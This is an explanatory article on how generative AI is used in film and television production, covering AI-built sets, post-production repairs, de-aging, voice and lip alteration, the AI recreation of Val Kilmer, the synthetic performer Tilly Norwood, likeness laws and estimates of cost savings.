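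Erwin had worked up to this on the biblical series *House of David*. Its first season had about 70 AI shots and its second about 400, and some of the second season's filming moved from Greece to an LED stage in Los Angeles. *Moses*, a three-part companion series starring Ben Kingsley, was filmed entirely in a studio. "We prepped it in three weeks, and shot it in a week," Erwin told a conference audience, according to TheWrap.

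He thought of the series over Christmas, shot it in March and released it in May. The three weeks presumably leave out the writing and the trailer, and the effects artists still had about two months after the shoot. Even so, the series went from idea to release in less than five months, which is very fast for an epic and makes his account of the schedule believable. His comparison is harder to check, because the series was never made the old way. The Miami Herald reports that preparation alone would previously have taken six months.

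For the parting of the Red Sea, the team wrote text prompts for Luma's software and for Kling, a Chinese video model, and tried 18 versions of the scene. Erwin said generating the water took less than an hour instead of weeks. Kingsley then acted in front of a 360-degree LED wall showing a tidal wave, so he had something to react to.

Other scenes began with cheap physical sets. For a hallway in Pharaoh's palace, the crew used cardboard boxes as columns, and AI covered them with intricate carvings. The set had room for only 20 extras, so AI added hundreds more. It also extended partly built sets of sand and rock, and made Kingsley look younger in some scenes. Erwin did not use AI on Kingsley's performance, because he considers faces too intricate. Erwin had imagined a bald Moses, but after Kingsley gave his input, the team settled on weathered hair and a moustache.

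During the shoot, editors and AI artists on the production floor received each scene within minutes and showed nearly finished versions to Erwin and the cast. This is probably the most useful part of the method, because the crew can film a scene again while everyone is still there if something is wrong. On an ordinary effects film, a director may learn weeks later that an actor was looking in the wrong direction, when a new take means rebuilding the set and calling everyone back.

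Public accounts differ on how finished these pictures were. Luma's announcement quotes Erwin calling the process a "final pixel" workflow, the industry's term for images that can go straight into the finished programme. eNCA describes the quick backgrounds as a preview. Perhaps some were final and others temporary, but it is impossible to say how many without a list of shots. The size of the workforce is also uncertain. The Miami Herald gives a crew of 100, while Erwin told the conference that the series employed 600 people in Los Angeles. Both could be true if the larger figure includes people who worked away from the stage, but TheWrap doesn't break it down.

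In Religion Unplugged's *‘The Old Stories: Moses’ Offers Up A Biblical Epic With An Artificial Soul*, the critic Joseph Holmes complained that the AI was obvious in too many places and that one shot looked like a screensaver. In many other scenes, he couldn't tell real actors from generated ones and kept getting distracted trying to work it out. This is one critic's opinion, but it points to a drawback that Erwin's figures leave out. When a production uses AI to avoid hiring extras, viewers may start to doubt that the people it did hire are real.

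### "Young Washington"

Erwin's film about the young George Washington, released in July, used AI in a more limited way. In its best-known scene, Washington and a companion nearly drown in an icy river. Erwin told Variety, in an interview reprinted by Hiru News, that the crew built a 50-foot pool in Ireland, filled it with real water, and filmed close-ups of the actors in it with a raft and fake ice. AI then helped create the wider shots by extending the pool into a large river. The water wasn't cold, which removed the main danger to the actors. The Economist's brief description of the scene, as a torrent superimposed on a 50-foot trench, makes it sound more artificial than it was.

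About 100 shots in the film involved AI. Erwin employed five AI artists, who used several tools, including Amazon's Project Nara and Luma's software. They generated some of the establishing shots, which show the audience where a scene takes place, and helped depict real cannons, rented by the crew, being fired. For large crowds, the production used older effects methods to multiply the extras it had filmed.

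The team also used AI to make a scene that Erwin had failed to get during the main shoot. He filmed two Wonder Project employees in street clothes, and AI turned them into British soldiers in period uniform on horseback. Normally he would have needed costumes, horses and riders, or gone without the scene.

eNCA calls *Young Washington* the first feature film built on Innovative Dreams' method of adding AI surroundings within minutes of a take. That doesn't fit well with what Erwin told Variety. He described a shoot in Ireland with real water, rented cannons and plenty of extras, and said nothing about instant backgrounds. Most of the AI work he described changed or added to footage after the cameras had stopped, so the film is better evidence of AI in post-production than on the set.

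## What is AI used for after filming?

On 16 July 2026, Netflix made the largest disclosure so far about AI in film-making. It told investors in its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that productions had used generative AI "in roughly 300 of our titles" that year. The largest share of the work was in post-production, as it was on *Young Washington*.

Netflix's figure of 300 titles takes up one sentence of a letter mostly about revenue and viewing. Netflix named three of the titles and none of the software. It didn't specify how much AI a title had to use to be counted, so a series with one AI storyboard might count the same as a series with an AI-generated battle. It also didn't give the total number of titles it worked on, so outsiders can't tell whether 300 is most of them. It is unclear whether all 300 came out in 2026 or some were still in production.

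The Economist gave the figure for "AI" in general, but according to the letter, Netflix was counting generative AI, which should exclude ordinary noise removal and other older machine learning. Comparing the 300 titles with the single one in 2025 would still be misleading. *The Eternaut* became known as Netflix's first because AI made an effects shot that viewers saw, while the 300 may include titles that used AI only for planning.

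Netflix also had a reason to make AI sound widespread and useful. Gerut (2026) reported in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* that the company's revenue growth was slowing while its spending on programmes could reach $20bn this year, up from $17.1bn in 2025. But a listed company risks legal trouble if it misleads its shareholders, so the count is probably accurate under whatever definition Netflix used.

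### The scenes that Netflix has described

The best-documented example is the collapsing building in *The Eternaut*. In TheWrap's *Inside Netflix’s Bid to Supercharge Faster, More Efficient VFX Through Virtual Production*, Kevin Baillie of Eyeline, Netflix's effects company, said the series' makers wanted to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires, but had ten days left and had already committed their budget elsewhere. Eyeline estimated that conventional effects would have cost about ten times as much as AI, and Sarandos told investors that AI was also ten times faster. Nobody made the conventional version, so both figures are based on estimates of what it would have required. Baillie said conventional effects would have been impossible with the time and money left, so the alternative was probably to leave out the collapse.

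Eyeline made the scene with commercial video diffusion models, which Netflix would not name. Baillie said there were three big ones and that Eyeline had tested most of them. He thought what mattered was the "ingredients" that artists put in, by which he presumably meant conditioning inputs such as stills and masks.

A year later, Eyeline seemed to have changed its approach. *«Не просто жмём кнопки»*, an article in the Russian film publication Фильм Про, covered a talk that Eyeline vice-president Mohsen Mousavi gave at a conference in Turin in October 2026. According to the article, Eyeline now relies on its own models and research, avoids ready-made generators, and has a system of 40 cinema cameras for collecting data. The models may not be entirely its own, because Netflix's researchers have built several of their published tools on openly available models such as Wan.

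Mousavi called the method "hybrid production". Eyeline's artists begin with a real performance and use AI to change the location, crowd, lighting or camera position around it. Actors can work on a sparse set under flat, even light, and the artists add detailed surroundings and reflections later. Flat light helps because it casts few hard shadows that artists would have to remove before adding new ones.

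The Brazilian drama *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri*, about the 1970 World Cup, used some of these techniques. Its stadium scenes needed huge crowds that reacted to the match, which Eyeline made by combining real footage, conventional computer graphics and generated images. Mousavi said that conventional methods alone would have been very hard on the production's budget. Generated images work well for distant crowds because viewers have no earlier shot of each spectator for comparison, and hardly anyone will notice if one changes slightly between shots.

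Mousavi estimated that generative models can do 60% to 70% of a job, but said the rest is what counts in film. Artists still have to keep faces steady, raise the resolution and give the director full control. The percentages are one executive's impression, but they fit the flaws that researchers and freelancers report.

Eyeline also finds water difficult, even though Jon Erwin's team managed to generate the parting of the Red Sea. The difference is probably that Erwin could pick the version he liked from several attempts, while an effects artist may need a wave to break at a particular moment or move in a way that real water cannot. Eyeline is therefore working on tools that let artists set the thickness, speed and foam of generated water at chosen frames.

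The director Doug Liman works in a similar way on *Bitcoin*, with Casey Affleck and Gal Gadot. The actors perform on a real stage, and AI creates the locations and lighting around them. About 150 AI specialists work on these elements, according to Фильм Про's *Голливуд перестаёт бояться ИИ*, which summarizes a Variety feature.

Netflix has explained much less about the Indian production *Glory*. In its shareholder letter, Netflix lists *Glory*, *Brasil 70* and the documentary series *The American Experiment* together as having used AI for enhanced crowds, historical battles and establishing shots. It does not say which production used AI for which effect. The crowds clearly fit *Brasil 70*, and The Economist places battles in *The American Experiment*, so *Glory* may have used AI for the establishing shots.

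### AI images in documentaries

*The American Experiment* has five episodes, with Martin Sheen as the voice of George Washington and interviews with present-day politicians. Its 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage average a little over three minutes an episode. "AI-enhanced" could mean either that software added soldiers behind real actors or that it generated an entire battle.

Sarandos said that AI halved the time and cost of those minutes. He also told analysts that it expanded the series in ways that "just wouldn't have been feasible before", according to the broadcasting trade site IBC. If so, the savings were on scenes Netflix would not otherwise have paid for, and AI let the series show more without necessarily reducing its cost.

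Steven Soderbergh used nine minutes and 40 seconds of AI-generated images in a documentary about John Lennon. He told Variety that they made the film better, and that many critics condemn the technology without trying to understand what it can do. He thinks the discussion would have been very different if he had spent $2.5m and two years making the same footage with conventional effects. Фильм Про reports that he also plans to use AI in a film starring Wagner Moura about the Spanish-American War.

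Soderbergh has a point, since a conventional effect would be no more authentic than a generated one. But his test, whether the images improve the film, suits fiction better than documentary, because viewers may mistake a realistic picture of the past for a record of it. They are less likely to do so with a drawing or an obvious re-enactment.

There are probably practical reasons why both of these long stretches of AI footage are in documentaries, and why Darren Aronofsky's studio chose American history for its AI docudrama. No camera recorded Washington's battles, and a film built around an interview needs something to show while people talk. The AI footage also doesn't have to match a lead actor's performance in the shots before and after it, which avoids one of the hardest problems in live-action drama.

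### What Netflix bought with InterPositive

InterPositive is meant for productions that do have to match existing footage. Ben Affleck founded the company in 2022 and did not mention it publicly for four years, according to The Next Web (2026). It had about a dozen employees when Netflix bought it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026). A few days later, Bloomberg's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million* (2026) put the maximum price at $600m, some of it dependent on performance targets. TechRadar reports that Netflix's quarterly filing later gave the figure as $587m in cash. That is almost $50m per employee, so Netflix must expect a great deal from the technology.

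Affleck described how his team built it in Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*. They filmed their own training material on a soundstage, under conditions like those of a full production. They then trained a model on how shots look and fit together, with terms that directors and cinematographers already use. They deliberately limited the material and focused it on filmmaking techniques instead of actors' performances.

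A production then adds its own dailies, the raw footage from each day's shoot, to create what TheWrap calls a "mini-model" for that film or series. The process sounds like the fine-tuning that other developers use. Film-makers can use the mini-model to correct lighting, replace a background, reframe a shot or add one the crew never filmed. If an editor needs a close-up of a door closing, for example, a general video generator would have no footage of that door to work from. A model trained on the dailies has examples of the door, the room and the light that afternoon, so its version should fit the scene much better.

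"It's not about text prompting or generating something from nothing," Affleck said in a video quoted by Jon Peddie Research. The software does work from the production's own material, but a shot that nobody filmed is still a generated shot, however well it matches. Netflix called the products "AI-powered tools" in its announcement to film-makers, but told investors in its *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that the purchase would give creators more "GenAI tools".

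Video models usually learn from enormous collections of clips, and a small company could film only a tiny fraction of that. InterPositive may have found a way to train its model on less, or it may have started from a model someone else had trained. Affleck's account does not make clear which. This matters to anyone who likes the company for filming its own data, because an existing model could have been trained on other people's films.

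Public evidence that InterPositive's software works on a finished film remains thin, given how much Netflix paid for it. Affleck said that he had used AI "for lots of things" in his thriller *Animals*, which Netflix released in October, but he declined to list them, comparing himself to a magician who would spoil the show by explaining the tricks. The A.V. Club's *Ben Affleck praises his "ethical" AI use in new film Animals* presents the use of InterPositive's software as certain, although the remarks it quotes do not identify the tools. In July, Sarandos had told analysts that it was still "early days" for results from the purchase.

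### INKubator and Netflix's other animation

Animation usually has no footage to repair, so a generator would make the characters and their movements itself. Netflix is trying this at its INKubator unit. Job advertisements described the unit as a "creative-led, GenAI-native animation studio" that would make shorts and specials with experimental AI methods. The trade site Cartoon Brew found the advertisements in May (Lang, 2026, *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026*). After the site published its story, Netflix changed the emphasis and described INKubator as an "artist-led animation incubator" for developing stories from properties it already has.

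Netflix added that films from Netflix Animation Studios would continue to use traditional animation techniques. Lang thinks the 300-title figure may make some people doubt this. The figure does not contradict Netflix's assurance, since all three titles that Netflix named are live-action, but Netflix did not rule out animated titles among the other 297 or so. As Lang reports it, the assurance covers only that studio's films, not animated series or animation that Netflix buys from other companies.

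### Routine repairs to picture and sound

Much of post-production consists of small jobs that audiences never notice but that come up on almost every production. TheWrap reported that most of Eyeline's work in 2025 went into improving or replacing tools that effects artists already used and into helping with pre-production.

AI is used for rotoscoping, which means cutting a figure out of a shot frame by frame so that an artist can put something new behind it. To do this by hand, the artist draws an outline around the actor, jumps ahead a few frames and corrects it, and the computer fills in the outlines between. If the actor is waving both arms, most frames may need corrections. An AI tool can start from a click or a rough outline and predict which pixels belong to the actor in every frame. The artist then fixes the mistakes, which tend to appear around hair, fingers and anything blurred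 by movement, because a single pixel there can contain both actor and background.

Better rotoscoping sometimes lets a crew film without a green screen, which is particularly useful to small productions. *AI-powered Virtual Production*, a 2025 session at the computer-graphics conference SIGGRAPH, covered ways for independent teams to combine ordinary filming with AI tools that cut out figures and change the light on them. Relighting software estimates which way each surface faces, then works out how light from a new lamp or sunset would fall on it. Eyeline's FlashDepth estimates how far each part of a moving shot is from the camera. An artist can use these estimates to put fog behind an actor but in front of a distant building.

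Clean-up means removing things that should not be in the picture, such as a microphone or a satellite dish on an eighteenth-century roof. If the camera moves, the background hidden in one frame may be visible in another, and an artist can copy it across. If it is never visible, someone has to invent it. Generative AI can now produce several versions, and tools like Netflix's VOID are also designed to correct the object's effects on its surroundings. If software generated the patch that replaced a microphone, the title might belong among Netflix's 300, even though a producer may not think of the removal as generative AI. If many of the 300 titles used AI only for jobs this small, the total is less dramatic than it sounds.

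Sound editors have a similar problem with unwanted noise. A microphone on set picks up traffic, rain and the wind machine as well as the actors. Older filters mainly turn down particular frequencies, and since speech and noise share many frequencies, they damage the voice as well. A neural network can learn from recordings of clean speech with noise added, until it can separate one from the other in a new recording. If the editor pushes it too far, the voice becomes thin or watery. The actor may then have to record the line again in a studio, trying to match a performance from months before. (Dubbing and software that changes the voice itself are a different matter, because they alter the performance.)

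There is little good evidence of how often films use these sound tools. Фильм Про's *Бен Аффлек использовал ИИ в своём новом фильме* mentions removing wind-machine noise, automatic rotoscoping and tracking faces to make actors look younger. It says modern software saves hundreds of hours of effects work, but cites no measurement and names no production. The claim is plausible for a film with many effects shots, though the time saved depends on how much of the software's output artists have to correct.

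### Finding and assembling footage

The Economist lists editing among the tasks AI now does, but does not name a film edited with AI's help. AI could help editors find the right footage, since a crew shoots far more than the finished film can use. Speech recognition can transcribe every take and match it to the script, so that an editor can call up all the readings of one line. Image recognition can find every close-up of a hand.

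Software could also use the matched script to put together a rough first version, with one take of each scene in the right order. This would save an assistant some time. The editor would still have to choose the best take and decide how long to hold it, because a pause that looks like a mistake in the transcript may be the best moment in the scene.

A patent that InterPositive received in December 2025 is the closest thing to public technical evidence in this area. It lists Affleck as the inventor and describes a model that watches footage and writes captions about how the crew filmed it, according to Follows. Ordinary image recognition might label a shot "man in kitchen", while a caption about technique could add that the camera moves slowly towards him in low light from a window.

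An editor could search captions like these, but InterPositive may have wanted them mainly for training. A video model is more likely to follow an instruction about a camera move if its training captions mentioned camera moves. That would fit Affleck's aim of building tools that use film-makers' own vocabulary. The patent shows that his company developed a method, though not that any editor has used it on a film.

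### Turning old series into vertical clips

Studios can also use AI on programmes they finished years ago. Social Department, a start-up in Los Angeles, cuts old series into scenes and distributes them on social media for the studios. Its founder, Jonathan Verk, told The Economist that AI is particularly useful for turning horizontal video into vertical video for phones. Streaming services want vertical video too. Netflix said in its first-quarter letter that it planned to launch vertical video that month as part of a redesign for phones.

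The conversion is awkward because the two formats have so little in common. A vertical video is nine units wide for every 16 high. If the software keeps the full height of a 1080p picture, the new frame can be only about 608 pixels wide instead of 1,920:

1,080 × 9 ÷ 16 = 607.5

That crop discards 68% of the picture, so the software has to recognize who is speaking or moving and slide the frame smoothly to follow them. It could instead keep the full width and generate new picture above and below, but it would then have to invent 68% of the vertical frame. The Economist does not say which method Social Department uses, how many series the company has converted or how many people watch the clips.

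Live broadcasts are harder to convert to vertical video than old series, which somebody can check before posting. Amazon Web Services works with Fox Sports to convert broadcasts with very little delay, so the software has to follow the play without footage of where the ball goes next. In a series, close-ups usually crop well, but if two characters are sitting at opposite ends of a sofa, the vertical frame fits only one. The software, or the person checking it, has to choose between the one who is talking and the one who is reacting, although the director chose to show both.

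## How are actors' faces and voices copied or invented?

Most of the AI work described so far changes an actor's surroundings, but software can also change the actor. It can alter an actor's performance, for example by making a face younger or correcting an accent. It can produce a digital replica, a computer-made likeness of a real performer, and put it in scenes the performer never acted. It can also invent a synthetic performer, a character who is not a recognisable copy of anyone.

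De-aging an actor and replicating a dead one use much of the same technology, but they differ in who acted the scene. If Tom Hanks plays a teenager and software gives him his younger face, he still chooses how to walk and when to smile. A replica of a dead actor can be just as close a likeness, but another person or the software makes those choices.

### A younger face on the monitor

Robert Zemeckis's *Here* (2024) follows a character played by Tom Hanks from high school to old age. The effects company Metaphysic changed how old he looked with a generative AI tool fast enough to use on set. According to Perkins Coie's *For Hollywood, AI Is a Double-Edged Sword*, a reprint of a Hollywood Reporter article from December 2024, each shot that needed a younger Hanks had two monitors, one showing what the camera saw and the other showing him at his character's age.

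A common way to replace a face uses an encoder, which compresses a picture of a face into a list of numbers, and two decoders, which turn such lists back into pictures. Suppose that a is a picture of Hanks today and b is one from an early film. Training reduces this loss, averaged over many pictures:

L = ‖D₁(E(a)) − a‖² + ‖D₂(E(b)) − b‖²

E is the encoder. D₁ learns to draw only the older face, and D₂ only the younger one. As with the video models, the squared difference measures how far each redrawn picture is from the original. Both decoders depend on the same encoder, so its numbers tend to describe what the two sets of pictures have in common, such as the expression, the angle of the head and the direction of the light. The wrinkles, or the lack of them, are left to the decoders. To make a new shot younger, the program encodes today's face and then switches decoders:

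younger face = D₂(E(a))

If the program works, Hanks's current expression appears on his younger face. The program needs many pictures of that younger face, from different angles and in different light, so it suits a star with 40 years of films much better than an actor who has appeared in two.

De-aging also changes only the face, not the body. Hanks was in his sixties, and a smooth face looks odd on a man who struggles to get up from a sofa. After almost every take, he ran back to the monitors and then adjusted his movements, walking with more spring as the young man and moving more stiffly as the old one. Seeing the younger face during the shoot let him try again, as seeing nearly finished scenes did for the cast of *Moses*. The monitor presumably showed a preview that artists refined later, but it was good enough to guide his performance.

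### Hungarian vowels and English lips

Voice conversion similarly replaces one speaker's voice with another's. One part of the software identifies the speech sounds in a recording and when they occur. Another part, trained on recordings of the target speaker, produces the same sounds in that speaker's voice. The rhythm and emphasis can come from the person who spoke the line, whereas software that reads out written text has to generate them.

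In Brady Corbet's *The Brutalist*, the English-speaking actors Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones speak Hungarian in some scenes. The editor, Dávid Jancsó, caused an argument during the 2025 Oscar campaign when he told a trade site how the production had improved the actors' accents. *AI & the Film Industry* (Hannan, 2026) explains that the production gave a model from the company Respeecher recordings of Jancsó speaking Hungarian, and the model then modified the actors' pronunciation. Corbet replied that the software had refined certain vowels and letters and that nobody had changed any English dialogue.

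According to Corbet, this was close to ordinary dialogue editing. Sound editors have long replaced a bad syllable with a better one from another take by the same actor, but here part of the pronunciation came from the editor. Brody still won the Oscar for best actor. *Emilia Pérez*, another nominee that year, used Respeecher to extend the vocal range of one of its lead actresses. That seems a larger change, because it let the character do something the performer could not.

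In a dubbed film, the actors' lips still form words in the original language. To fix this, developers train a model on clips of people talking with their mouths hidden, and it learns to fill in the mouth using the soundtrack and the rest of the face. Given a new soundtrack, it draws lips that fit the new words. A line may still be too long for the shot, and the model has little information to use when an actor turns away or covers the mouth with a hand. Because the cheeks and jaw have to move too, changing the lips may also slightly change the actor's expression.

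The Swedish science-fiction film *UFO Sweden* reached American cinemas in May 2025 as *Watch the Skies*. The original actors recorded their lines again in English, and software from the company Flawless altered their mouths on screen to match.

Amazon tried nearly the reverse in late 2025, when it put AI-generated English voices on several anime series, including *Banana Fish*. Viewers and voice actors complained about the flat delivery, and Amazon soon removed the English versions. Lip movements hardly mattered, because anime characters have simple mouths that rarely match the words exactly. The two cases suggest that AI dubbing is easier to accept when a person still speaks the lines, but the *Watch the Skies* method costs more because it requires bringing back the actors, who have to speak the second language well enough.

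### Val Kilmer in "As Deep as the Grave"

Studios had recreated dead actors before 2026. Perkins Coie's reprint mentions *Furiosa* and *Alien: Romulus*, for which Metaphysic helped bring back characters from earlier films with the consent of the actors' estates, which were paid. *As Deep as the Grave* goes much further with Kilmer, who never filmed a scene for it but is on screen for an hour and 17 minutes, according to the director in an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026).

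The independent film follows the archaeologists Ann and Earl Morris in the American Southwest in the 1920s. Kilmer had signed on years earlier to play Father Fintan, a Catholic priest and Native American spiritualist. The filmmakers, brothers Coerte and John Voorhees, had built much of the story around him, but he withdrew at the last minute because of his health. They began shooting in New Mexico in the autumn of 2020 without the character and later decided that the story needed him. Kilmer died of pneumonia in April 2025, aged 65.

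The brothers then approached Kilmer's children, Mercedes and Jack. Both supported the idea, and the estate gave permission and was paid. The filmmakers recreated Kilmer at several ages from the family's video archives, according to The Journal's *Val Kilmer to return to the big screen via AI* (2026). John Voorhees told Good Morning America (2026) that they also used family photographs and voice recordings. Performers stood inside a ring of cameras for Netflix's researchers, but Kilmer had died, so his replica had to be made from existing material.

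It is less clear what Kilmer himself agreed to. Outlaw (2026), in *Full Scene of AI-Generated Val Kilmer Called "Impressive" By Some*, reports that he approved the AI performance, but the news-agency and ABC reports describe only the approval of his family and estate. John Voorhees has spoken of Kilmer's "permission" and "blessing" to fulfil the character, which could refer to the role he accepted years ago. Kilmer was not hostile to the technology. After cancer treatment damaged his voice, he had a software company recreate it, and the makers of *Top Gun: Maverick* altered his voice digitally for his last screen role. But he was alive to hear both results and could have rejected them.

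In *Does AI-Resurrection Harm the Dead?*, the philosopher Burkett (2026) considers whether the film could wrong Kilmer. If only pain can harm a person, nothing can harm the dead. If frustrating someone's desires is also a harm, a replica could harm an actor who had objected to one, just as cremation might wrong someone who had asked for burial. On that view, the film does not seem to harm Kilmer, because he wanted to be in it. But Burkett notes that people's desires change, and some philosophers count only the desires a person still has when the event happens, which rules out any harm to the dead.

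Kilmer wanted to play Father Fintan, and Burkett concludes rather quickly that he would have wanted software to play the role. An actor who wants a part usually wants to decide how to play it. Kilmer's daughter believes he would have welcomed the replica, which is good evidence because she knew him well, but she is judging a choice he never had to make in this form.

The brothers have been fairly careful in how they describe the performance. Coerte Voorhees said Kilmer "influenced" it, rather than calling it a Kilmer performance. They also compared it to an actor portraying a historical figure, as Kilmer did when he played Jim Morrison in *The Doors*. That comparison is weaker, because audiences knew they were watching Kilmer interpret Morrison, while Father Fintan's appeal is that he looks and sounds like Kilmer.

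Kilmer's entire part is a recreation, but the makers have not explained how they did it, except to call the process painstaking. In one scene, a man attacks Kilmer's character, Father Fintan. The makers may have filmed a stand-in and used software to replace him or her with Kilmer, or they may have generated the fight with a video model. If they used a stand-in, at least some of the acting would be the work of someone the publicity has not named.

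The film is not out yet. In April the brothers hoped to release it in 2026, but ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026) gives a release date of 2027. Coerte Voorhees is cutting the film from a reported four and a half hours, so the hour and 17 minutes may shrink too.

Reactions to the AI replica of Val Kilmer rest on short extracts. Futurism pointed out that his face was conveniently shadowed by a hood in one clip from the April trailer. A three-minute scene released at the start of December was a much harder test, because it showed Kilmer half-naked in full daylight, with a fight and several close-ups. Outlaw was impressed by how well the figure held together, and some viewers online wrote that they would not have known it was AI. Others called the acting empty or did not want to see a computer imitate an actor they loved. The A.V. Club's *Cinematic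 necromancers say AI Val Kilmer could be "an Avatar moment"* (2026) mocked the brothers' prediction, quoted in its headline, and called the replica a hollow mimic. The scene makes it hard to dismiss the technology on looks alone, but the makers chose those three minutes, and they don't show whether an audience will care about Father Fintan for more than an hour.

### Tilly Norwood

Norwood's creator, Eline van der Velden, is a former actor who runs the London studio Particle6. The character first appeared in July 2025 in the short film *AI Commissioner*, which ChatGPT wrote, according to *Would you watch a film with an AI actor?* (Hume, 2025). Few people in Hollywood paid attention until September, when van der Velden announced an AI talent studio in Zurich and said that agents were interested in signing Norwood. She had earlier talked of making the character "the next Scarlett Johansson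 or Natalie Portman" (Michigan Public, 2025).

A synthetic performer needs no actor's archive, but somebody has to choose a face and keep it consistent. WDEF's *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film* reports that Van der Velden's team went through some 2,000 versions of Norwood before the launch. Business Today's *AI 'Actor' Tilly Norwood Set To 'Star' in First Feature Film* (2026) says Van der Velden used her own likeness to form the character's mannerisms, so Norwood still relies partly on human acting. An early sketch reportedly needed ten pieces of software, according to IBM's *AI actor Tilly Norwood is getting a feature film* (2026). Different systems may produce the picture, the voice and the movement, and their outputs have to fit the same character.

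Actors were furious. SAG-AFTRA replied that Norwood was not an actor but a character generated by a program trained on the work of countless performers without permission or pay, and that it had no life experience to draw on. The complaint about training would apply to almost any character from a general video model, even one that resembled no particular actor. This objection is broader than the one about replicas and harder to settle, because no single actor can identify the character as a copy of themselves.

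Van der Velden has changed how she describes Norwood since the launch. In December 2025 she told ABC that replacing human actors was "absolutely not my plan". By summer 2026 she was describing Norwood as a way to show the creative industry what AI can do and to help film-makers learn the tools. ABC News' *AI-generated 'actress' Tilly Norwood making feature film debut in 'Misaligned'* (2026) reports that she also thinks people take the character too seriously. Norwood can reasonably be seen as partly an advertisement for Particle6, but she is still a threat to actors if she succeeds in promoting acting without them.

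The AI actress Tilly Norwood has not had much success so far. In March 2026 her creator, Particle6, released a music video in which she sings about the backlash, and in July it announced a feature film, *Misaligned*, about an AI being who abandons its safety rules and becomes famous. Oman Observer's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026) noted that the character had not been in a film since her launch. *Misaligned* was then in early development. Both jobs came from Particle6, so they are not evidence that anyone else wants to cast a synthetic performer. The Academy has also excluded such performers from its awards.

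Particle6 plans to make nearly all of *Misaligned* with AI, but it will still use human writers, technicians and actors. The studio told the press that such work takes "substantial amounts of human craft, skill, judgement and time", according to Prothom Alo's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film*. IBM guesses that the film will mix fully generated scenes with a digital double driven by a person's recorded movements. If so, an actor would be giving much of Norwood's performance. In the plot, the character comes to feel ashamed of having been built from the whole of humanity, which is close to the union's complaint.

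### Consent, controls and compensation

Performers with good agents are trying to set terms for replicas instead of refusing them. The Economist reported that Creative Artists Agency's "three Cs" are consent, controls and compensation. Controls matter because a single agreement can cover many uses. An actor might agree to be made to look younger in one film but not to the use of a replica in a sequel, a nude scene or a political advertisement.

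The brothers who recreated Kilmer summarized SAG-AFTRA's guidelines in a list that differs slightly from the agency's, with "collaboration" in place of "controls". Collaboration may be the most anyone can offer a dead actor. Kilmer's family can supply photographs and turn down a scene, but Kilmer himself can't ask for another take the way Hanks did.

The formula works best for stars, who can refuse a bad offer. An extra who needs a day's pay is much less free to refuse a body scan. The union contracts set minimum terms for replicas and synthetic performers, but they do not bind companies that never signed them.

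In June 2026 the Human Consent Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by Cate Blanchett, launched a database in which people can record how AI systems may use their appearance and other parts of their identity, according to Фильм Про. The database is also meant to reach people without agents. It could help companies that want permission but don't know whom to ask, and make it harder for companies to plead ignorance. But a registered preference is not a contract, and it does little to stop a developer who never checks the database.

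### What the law requires

Before generative AI, many American states already had a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and image. An actor could sue a studio that used either without permission. But the right varies by state and restricts dramas less than commercials, so California and New York have added rules about digital replicas.

Two California laws took effect on 1 January 2025. AB 2602 covers contract clauses that let a company use a replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and no lawyer or union negotiated it for the performer. The law therefore helps non-union actors most. Under AB 1836, anyone who puts a replica of a deceased personality in a film without the estate's consent can owe at least $10,000, with exceptions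 for uses such as news, satire and some documentaries.

New York has a similar law on performers' contracts, which took effect the same day. A separate New York law has protected dead performers against some digital replicas since 2021, and in December 2025 the state strengthened it to require consent from their heirs or executors.

No comparable federal law covers replicas in general. The main proposal in Congress is the NO FAKES Act, which sponsors reintroduced in April 2025 but which had not passed by the end of that year. It would give everyone a national right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and require online platforms to take down unauthorised copies after a complaint. A national rule would matter most for clips that spread online, where the maker may be anonymous and the actor, platform and viewers may be in different states.

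These likeness laws do little about Tilly Norwood because they protect identifiable people. An actor would have to show that the character was a recognisable copy of them, and its creators have good reason to avoid making one. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers they knowingly use in commercials. The rule exempts advertisements for films in which the character appears in the same way, so a trailer for *Misaligned* would probably not need a label.

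## How much time and money does AI save?

Film-makers who use AI, whether on an actor's face or on the scenery behind it, usually defend it partly with a figure for the time or money it saved. A percentage saving comes from a short formula:

saving = 1 − A ÷ C

The fraction saved is (C − A) / C, where A is what the work actually cost and C is what it would have cost without AI. If a shot cost $20,000 with AI and would have cost $50,000 without it, the saving is 60%. The same formula gives the time saved if A and C are in days or weeks.

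A production can add up A from its invoices, but it has to estimate C because it makes each shot only once. The person making the estimate is usually selling the method or defending the decision to use it, partly because outsiders don't have the script, the budget or the list of shots.

Such estimates can still be useful. Effects companies price shots regularly, and an experienced one can probably estimate fairly well what a collapsing building would cost. A whole film is much harder to estimate, because a director who had to pay for every location would write and shoot it differently. It matters most whether anybody would really have chosen the alternative, because almost any method looks cheap next to the most expensive way of doing the same thing.

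### "Bitcoin"

The boldest claim for a live-action film concerns Doug Liman's thriller *Bitcoin*, also known as *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi*. TheWrap's *Inside Doug Liman's $70 Million AI-Made Movie Starring Casey Affleck* describes a reporter's visit to the London set in March 2026. The producers had turned a former car showroom into a stage wrapped in grey screen, after tests with blue and green gave poor results. Large lamps lit everything evenly, and X's on the walls marked where AI would later put the backgrounds. The crew built simple stand-ins for objects such as stairs and platforms.

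The actors wore real costumes, and the producers said that AI would not alter their performances. The production designer, Oliver Scholl, had started on the sets the previous October with drawings and 3D models, which his team then fed into the AI. The cinematographer lit each scene inside the program. The film was billed as the first "fully-generated, studio-quality" AI feature, even though its actors are real.

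The production had 107 cast members and 154 crew, and 100 of the crew worked on the 20-day shoot. Post-production was due to take 30 weeks and involve 55 AI artists. If all 55 worked throughout, they would put in 8,250 working days, about four times the shoot crew's total. Much of the labour therefore moved from the set to the computer, where it is cheaper partly because it requires no flights. By October, Фильм Про was reporting 150 AI specialists. Either the team had almost tripled while the budget stayed at $70m, or the two figures cover different groups of people.

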